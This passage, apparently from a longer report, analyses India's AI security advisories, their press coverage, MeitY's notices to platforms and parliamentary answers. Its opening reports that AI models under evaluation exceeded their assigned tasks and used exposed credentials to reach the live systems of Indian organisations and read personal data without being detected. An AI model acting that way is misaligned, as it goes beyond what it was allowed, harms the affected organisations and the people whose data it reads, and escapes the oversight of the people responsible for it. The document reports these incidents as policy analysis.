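On 15 October 2026 CERT-In published a critical-rated advisory on AI agents, CIAD-2026-0049, that bears directly on this dispute. Several AI companies had told CERT-In that, during research and evaluation, their models had exceeded their assigned tasks, reached the live systems of Indian organisations, and read business records, including personal data. Separately, CERT-In had found criminals using freely available agent tools to attack Indian targets for money.

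CERT-In called the underlying weaknesses "conventional". In the cases that the AI companies disclosed, the models got in with credentials and connection settings that organisations had left exposed, for example in public code repositories, or through cloud permissions that were too generous. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) adds that some credentials and keys were in source code and in the histories of public repositories. None of the affected organisations had noticed. (Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) has "most" of them unaware, but CERT-In's own text has none detecting the access.)

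Mint's columnist could take this as vindication, because even an intruder that hardly anyone had in mind in May 2023 got in through mistakes that security specialists had warned about for many years. If those warnings had not persuaded these organisations to secure their credentials, a general notice about AI probably would not have either.

But the same finding undermines the claim that any reasonably serious company already had the basics in place. These organisations either lacked them or had precautions that failed, and they did not know until someone told them. In 2023 CERT-In advised auditing systems for "potential vulnerabilities and information disclosures", and that kind of search can find an exposed key. Some of its other measures would have helped little. Multi-factor authentication protects a person's login, but programs often identify themselves with a key alone. Monitoring how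 staff use chatbots does not reveal an agent arriving from outside. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard that intruders with valid credentials or unnecessary permissions can reach information without setting off alarms.

The disclosed cases are not a random sample. They may leave out organisations that spotted an agent early and locked it out, so the finding can't show how often Indian organisations miss such intrusions.

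The criminal campaign showed that, since 2023, agents had cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who repaired only some of their weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days. CERT-In's 2023 advice had asked for "regular" audits without naming an interval, so a company that audited once a year would have complied.

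## Press coverage and India's early responses to ChatGPT

Few people read a cyber agency's website, so whether CERT-In's advice reached individuals like the accountant depended largely on how journalists reported it. MediaNama's *India's cybersecurity agency warns about threats posed by AI models* (2023) came out the next day. Communications Today put the "misuse" of AI apps in its headline and credited Bloomberg under its report. OpenGov Asia used a neutral headline, *CERT-In Advisory on AI-Language Tech Applications*. The small news site KarmActive included the warning in a story about Google's developer conference, alternating between the two subjects. Mint, a national business daily, published a critical column on the advisory the following week.

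No headline mentioned a precaution. MediaNama's also presented the models as the source of the threat, although CERT-In had mostly described people misusing them or using their names. The summary under the headline corrected this by saying that threat actors could use the models.

Communications Today and OpenGov Asia both reported CERT-In's list of defensive uses. KarmActive omitted it but reported how many languages Google planned to add to Bard.

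OpenGov Asia's omissions were more harmful. It reported that CERT-In wanted "appropriate controls" on data but left out the advisory's most useful sentence, an instruction not to submit passwords or financial information. It also reported that users could request a promotional email in their own language and get it in good English, but not that criminals could use such emails for phishing, so the example read as a description of a translation service instead of a security risk.

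KarmActive did report the instruction about sensitive information. Its sentence on multi-factor authentication is garbled, but it seems to describe the usual purpose, keeping intruders out. So the odd reason given in Mint may have come from the columnist's paraphrase rather than from CERT-In.

The news reports almost entirely restated the advisory, and only Mint's columnist offered any analysis. OpenGov Asia added only two paragraphs on a new centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. Communications Today, OpenGov Asia and KarmActive quoted no outside specialist, cited no Indian victim and did not give ChatGPT's real web address. They could have used Meta's account of its fight against fake ChatGPT software, which came out only a week before the advisory.

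### From "no law" to notices for platforms

CERT-In published its advisory at a time when the government was saying that it did not intend to regulate AI. Over the next year and a half, ministers and officials responded in several different ways:

| Date | Who acted | Kind of act | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2023 | IT minister | Written answer to parliament | No AI law planned |
| 10 May 2023 | CERT-In | Security advisory to users and organisations | Take precautions with AI applications |
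| 9 June 2023 | Minister of state for IT | Public remarks | Regulate AI according to the harm it does users |
| 26 December 2023 | MeitY | Advisory to platforms | Follow existing rules and remove deepfakes |
| 1 March 2024 | MeitY | Advisory to platforms | Get permission before deploying untested models |
| 15 March 2024 | MeitY | Replacement advisory to platforms | Label such models; no permission needed |
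| November 2024 | CERT-In | Security advisory | Protect yourself against deepfakes |

In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in April, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw acknowledged ethical risks but said the government was not considering a law to regulate AI, according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, had written to the government asking for immediate regulation, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. In reply to a separate question about ChatGPT, the minister of state for IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said only that it had made "significant strides" and that such models still faced many challenges.

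That December, MeitY repeated part of Vaishnaw's answer in *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), another written reply to the Lok Sabha. The sentence on bias, privacy and unclear responsibility for harm is the same one the press quoted in April. The reply omits the statement that no law was planned and instead mentions the need for a framework with "guardrails".

Chandrasekhar had signalled this change in June. He said the government would regulate AI or any other technology "through the prism of user harm", according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm it can inflict on users* (2023). The government planned to do this through the Digital India Act, a proposed successor to the Information Technology Act. AsiaGlobal Online's *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* called this a U-turn.

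In April, the government said it was not considering any AI law, but by June it was describing what one might do. Calling this a reversal seems too strong, because Vaishnaw had ruled out regulating the growth of AI, while Chandrasekhar was talking about protecting users from any technology. Chandrasekhar also said he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies, according to BusinessWorld's *MoS Chandrasekhar says AI will be regulated only to prevent user harm*. In its December reply, MeitY said that the existing Act and its rules already protected citizens from user harms.

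MeitY next reminded online platforms of the IT Rules in a notice on deepfakes dated 26 December 2023, which Kumar (2023) reported in *MeitY issues second advisory to intermediaries to comply with IT Rules*. MeitY summarised the notice for the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, in *Misuse of Advance Technologies* (2024). Platforms were to tell users what content the rules prohibit, at registration and at every login, give them a simple way to report violations, and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes.

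MeitY went much further in its notice of 1 March 2024, telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) adds that MeitY also wanted labels and a consent pop-up warning that the output might be wrong, and traceable metadata in AI-generated content. National elections were approaching, and Google's Gemini had just given a controversial answer to a journalist's question about the prime minister.

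Two weeks later MeitY replaced the notice. Deccan Herald's *AI advisory IT ministry removes requirement for govt permission* (2024) reports that the new version dropped the permission requirement and a demand for a status report, but still required platforms to label unreliable models and comply immediately. MeitY's *Safeguarding Privacy and Addressing Bias in AI Applications* (2025) describes the ministry's notices to platforms as reminders of existing duties and advice on unlawful content, and does not mention the brief permission requirement.

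*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) interprets the reversal as a sign of agility. The reversal was quick, but an advisory is easy to issue as well as to withdraw. A ministry that had to take a permission rule through parliament would probably have noticed the problems earlier.

### Two kinds of advisory

CERT-In and MeitY both call these documents advisories, but CERT-In only recommends ways for readers to protect themselves, while MeitY tells companies how to treat other people's content and threatens consequences if they don't comply.

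That threat depends on section 79 of the Information Technology Act, often called the safe harbour, which protects a platform from liability for what its users post as long as it follows the due-diligence rules for intermediaries. In the December 2023 notice, MeitY warned that a platform that failed to comply would automatically lose this protection. Someone harmed by a fake video, or a prosecutor, could then pursue the platform as well as the person who posted it, and a court would have to decide whether the platform had broken the rules.

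When a MeitY notice repeats an existing rule, platforms are bound by the rule and would be even without the notice. This applies to the December instruction to remove impersonating content. The March 2024 permission requirement has a less clear basis in the rules, which cover what platforms host and how they handle complaints but set no approval procedure for AI models. IAPP had good reason to say that such advisories are not binding rules, but a large platform could still have found it unwise to challenge the ministry that oversees it.

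It was also unclear whether safe harbour covered the makers of chatbots in the first place. A social network mostly carries what its users write, whereas a chatbot produces the text itself. As late as July 2026, the government told parliament that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what the service does, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI.

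In December 2023 MeitY told platforms to take down deepfakes, and in November 2024 CERT-In published an advisory on how to stay protected against them. Someone who gets a phone call in a relative's cloned voice needs advice like CERT-In's, because there is nothing for a platform to take down.

CERT-In also continued to warn about AI-generated text. BOOM's *FraudGPT* describes a CERT-In alert about a chatbot of that name, which fraudsters were using to write phishing emails and build deceptive websites. FraudGPT was made for criminals, unlike the ordinary products whose misuse the 2023 advisory had covered.

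### What ministers later told parliament

For some time, the government did not cite the May 2023 advisory, even when members of parliament asked about its subject. On 8 December 2023, Parimal Nathwani asked in the Rajya Sabha about the "prevalent threats and dangers" of AI in India. Chandrasekhar replied in MeitY's *Threats and Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by listing offences under the Information Technology Act, including identity theft and cheating by impersonation, and the duties of platforms. He did not mention that CERT-In had warned about this kind of fraud seven months earlier.

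The Lok Sabha reply two days earlier had not mentioned CERT-In's advisory either. In February 2024 another member asked whether AI chatbots would let unskilled people manipulate others with synthetic content. Chandrasekhar again described the platform rules and did not mention the advisory. The ministry evidently treated AI's dangers as a matter of what platforms host, and a document about passwords and fake apps had little to do with that.

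On 11 December 2024, a year after Nathwani's question, the new minister of state, Jitin Prasada, gave the Lok Sabha an answer prepared by MeitY that listed 18 government initiatives on cyber threats. The twelfth item included the May 2023 advisory, and the fifteenth was the November 2024 deepfake advisory. This time the member had asked what the government was doing to raise awareness, so a published warning was an obvious thing to list. On the same day Vaishnaw told the house that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but that it would need a lot of consensus, as The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024) reports.

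Prasada cited an AI advisory again on 21 March 2025 but did not give its date. The description matches the one from December 2024 almost word for word, so this was very probably the same document. It was a poor fit for the question, which was about privacy and bias in AI systems. CERT-In had given advice on prompts that has some bearing on privacy, but had said nothing about bias.

By July 2026 the government seems to have stopped listing the advisory among its work on AI threats. Prasada gave the Lok Sabha a long account of that work, covered in Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). The reported account includes CERT-In's advisories of November 2024, March 2025 and April 2026, but not the one from May 2023. Prasada also cited a paper on software interfaces that CERT-In wrote with Mastercard in August 2023, so age alone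 does not explain the omission. However, the news agency that wrote the report may have shortened the list. Prasada did repeat one of the 2023 warnings in a stronger form, referring to "highly convincing multilingual social engineering campaigns".

These citations show that the ministry counted the advisory among its actions, but they are very weak evidence that the advisory had any effect. Prasada did not say in either answer how many people had read it, how many organisations had followed it or whether any attack had failed because of it. Ministers answer such questions by listing what the government has done, and a document would be listed whether or not anyone had read or adopted it.

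According to the July 2026 answer, CERT-In had run ten exercises on AI-driven threats in June and July, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. These figures count attendance at training held after the advisory and do not measure what those organisations changed after taking part.

Neither the ministers' answers nor the press reports name an organisation that changed its practice because of the May 2023 advisory. Some organisations probably circulated it to their staff. Even if many companies adopted new policies in the summer of 2023, that would be weak evidence of the advisory's influence, because large employers had begun restricting chatbots before CERT-In issued it and others could have copied them.

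By December 2024, CERT-In had approved 155 firms to carry out security audits. It could have asked them how many of their clients had rules on what staff may paste into a chatbot, and when those rules were introduced. Such a survey would show whether organisations had this precaution in place, though it would not isolate the effect of one advisory.

### Pakistan's advisories on ChatGPT

Pakistan's Cabinet Division, the office that supports the federal cabinet, issued its own advisories on ChatGPT on 19 June and 11 July 2023. Zehra (2023) reported in The News on 8 July that the Cabinet Division had named four dangers, all of which CERT-In had covered: malware, phishing emails, scam websites and disinformation. The Cabinet Division was more definite than CERT-In about malware, which it called "no longer a mere theoretical possibility" because people on dark-web forums were already discussing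 it. Its item on websites dealt with criminals using ChatGPT to build fake sites, but it did not list fake AI products, the threat with the best evidence.

Its list of measures was longer and stricter than CERT-In's. It banned the use of ChatGPT on official phones, while press accounts of CERT-In's advisory mention no ban. It also told users to confirm an emailed attachment by phone, text message or in person before downloading it, even when they trusted the sender. This check still works when an AI has written the email in perfect English, unlike CERT-In's advice to avoid suspicious links. The same document also includes instructions to format removable media and harden office computers, so an ordinary reader would have had to search for the advice on attachments.

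The Cabinet Division also acknowledged that AI could help people who defend computer systems. ProPakistani reported that remark, but Zehra left it out, much as KarmActive had left out CERT-In's list.

In June 2024 the Cabinet Division followed up with *Cyber Security Threats and Privacy Concerns*, which told people who handle extremely sensitive data not to use chatbots, or to mask the critical details if they had no alternative. It told others to turn off chat saving or delete sensitive conversations quickly. This advice was closer to what the accountant with a client's ledger needed than a ban on submitting financial data, though deleting a conversation does not guarantee that the company keeps no copy.

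### India's position in 2026

The government's formal policy is the India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems* (2025), the guidelines rely on existing laws, including the Information Technology Act and the data protection act, and leave enforcement to each sector's regulators. The government saw no need for a general AI law "at this stage".

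Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had binding duties on realistic AI-generated audio and video, the country's first legal obligations specific to AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. In October, Vaishnaw, who had told parliament in 2023 that no law was planned, said that AI's risks now warranted one, as reported in EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He had promised a consultation paper by early November, but it had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
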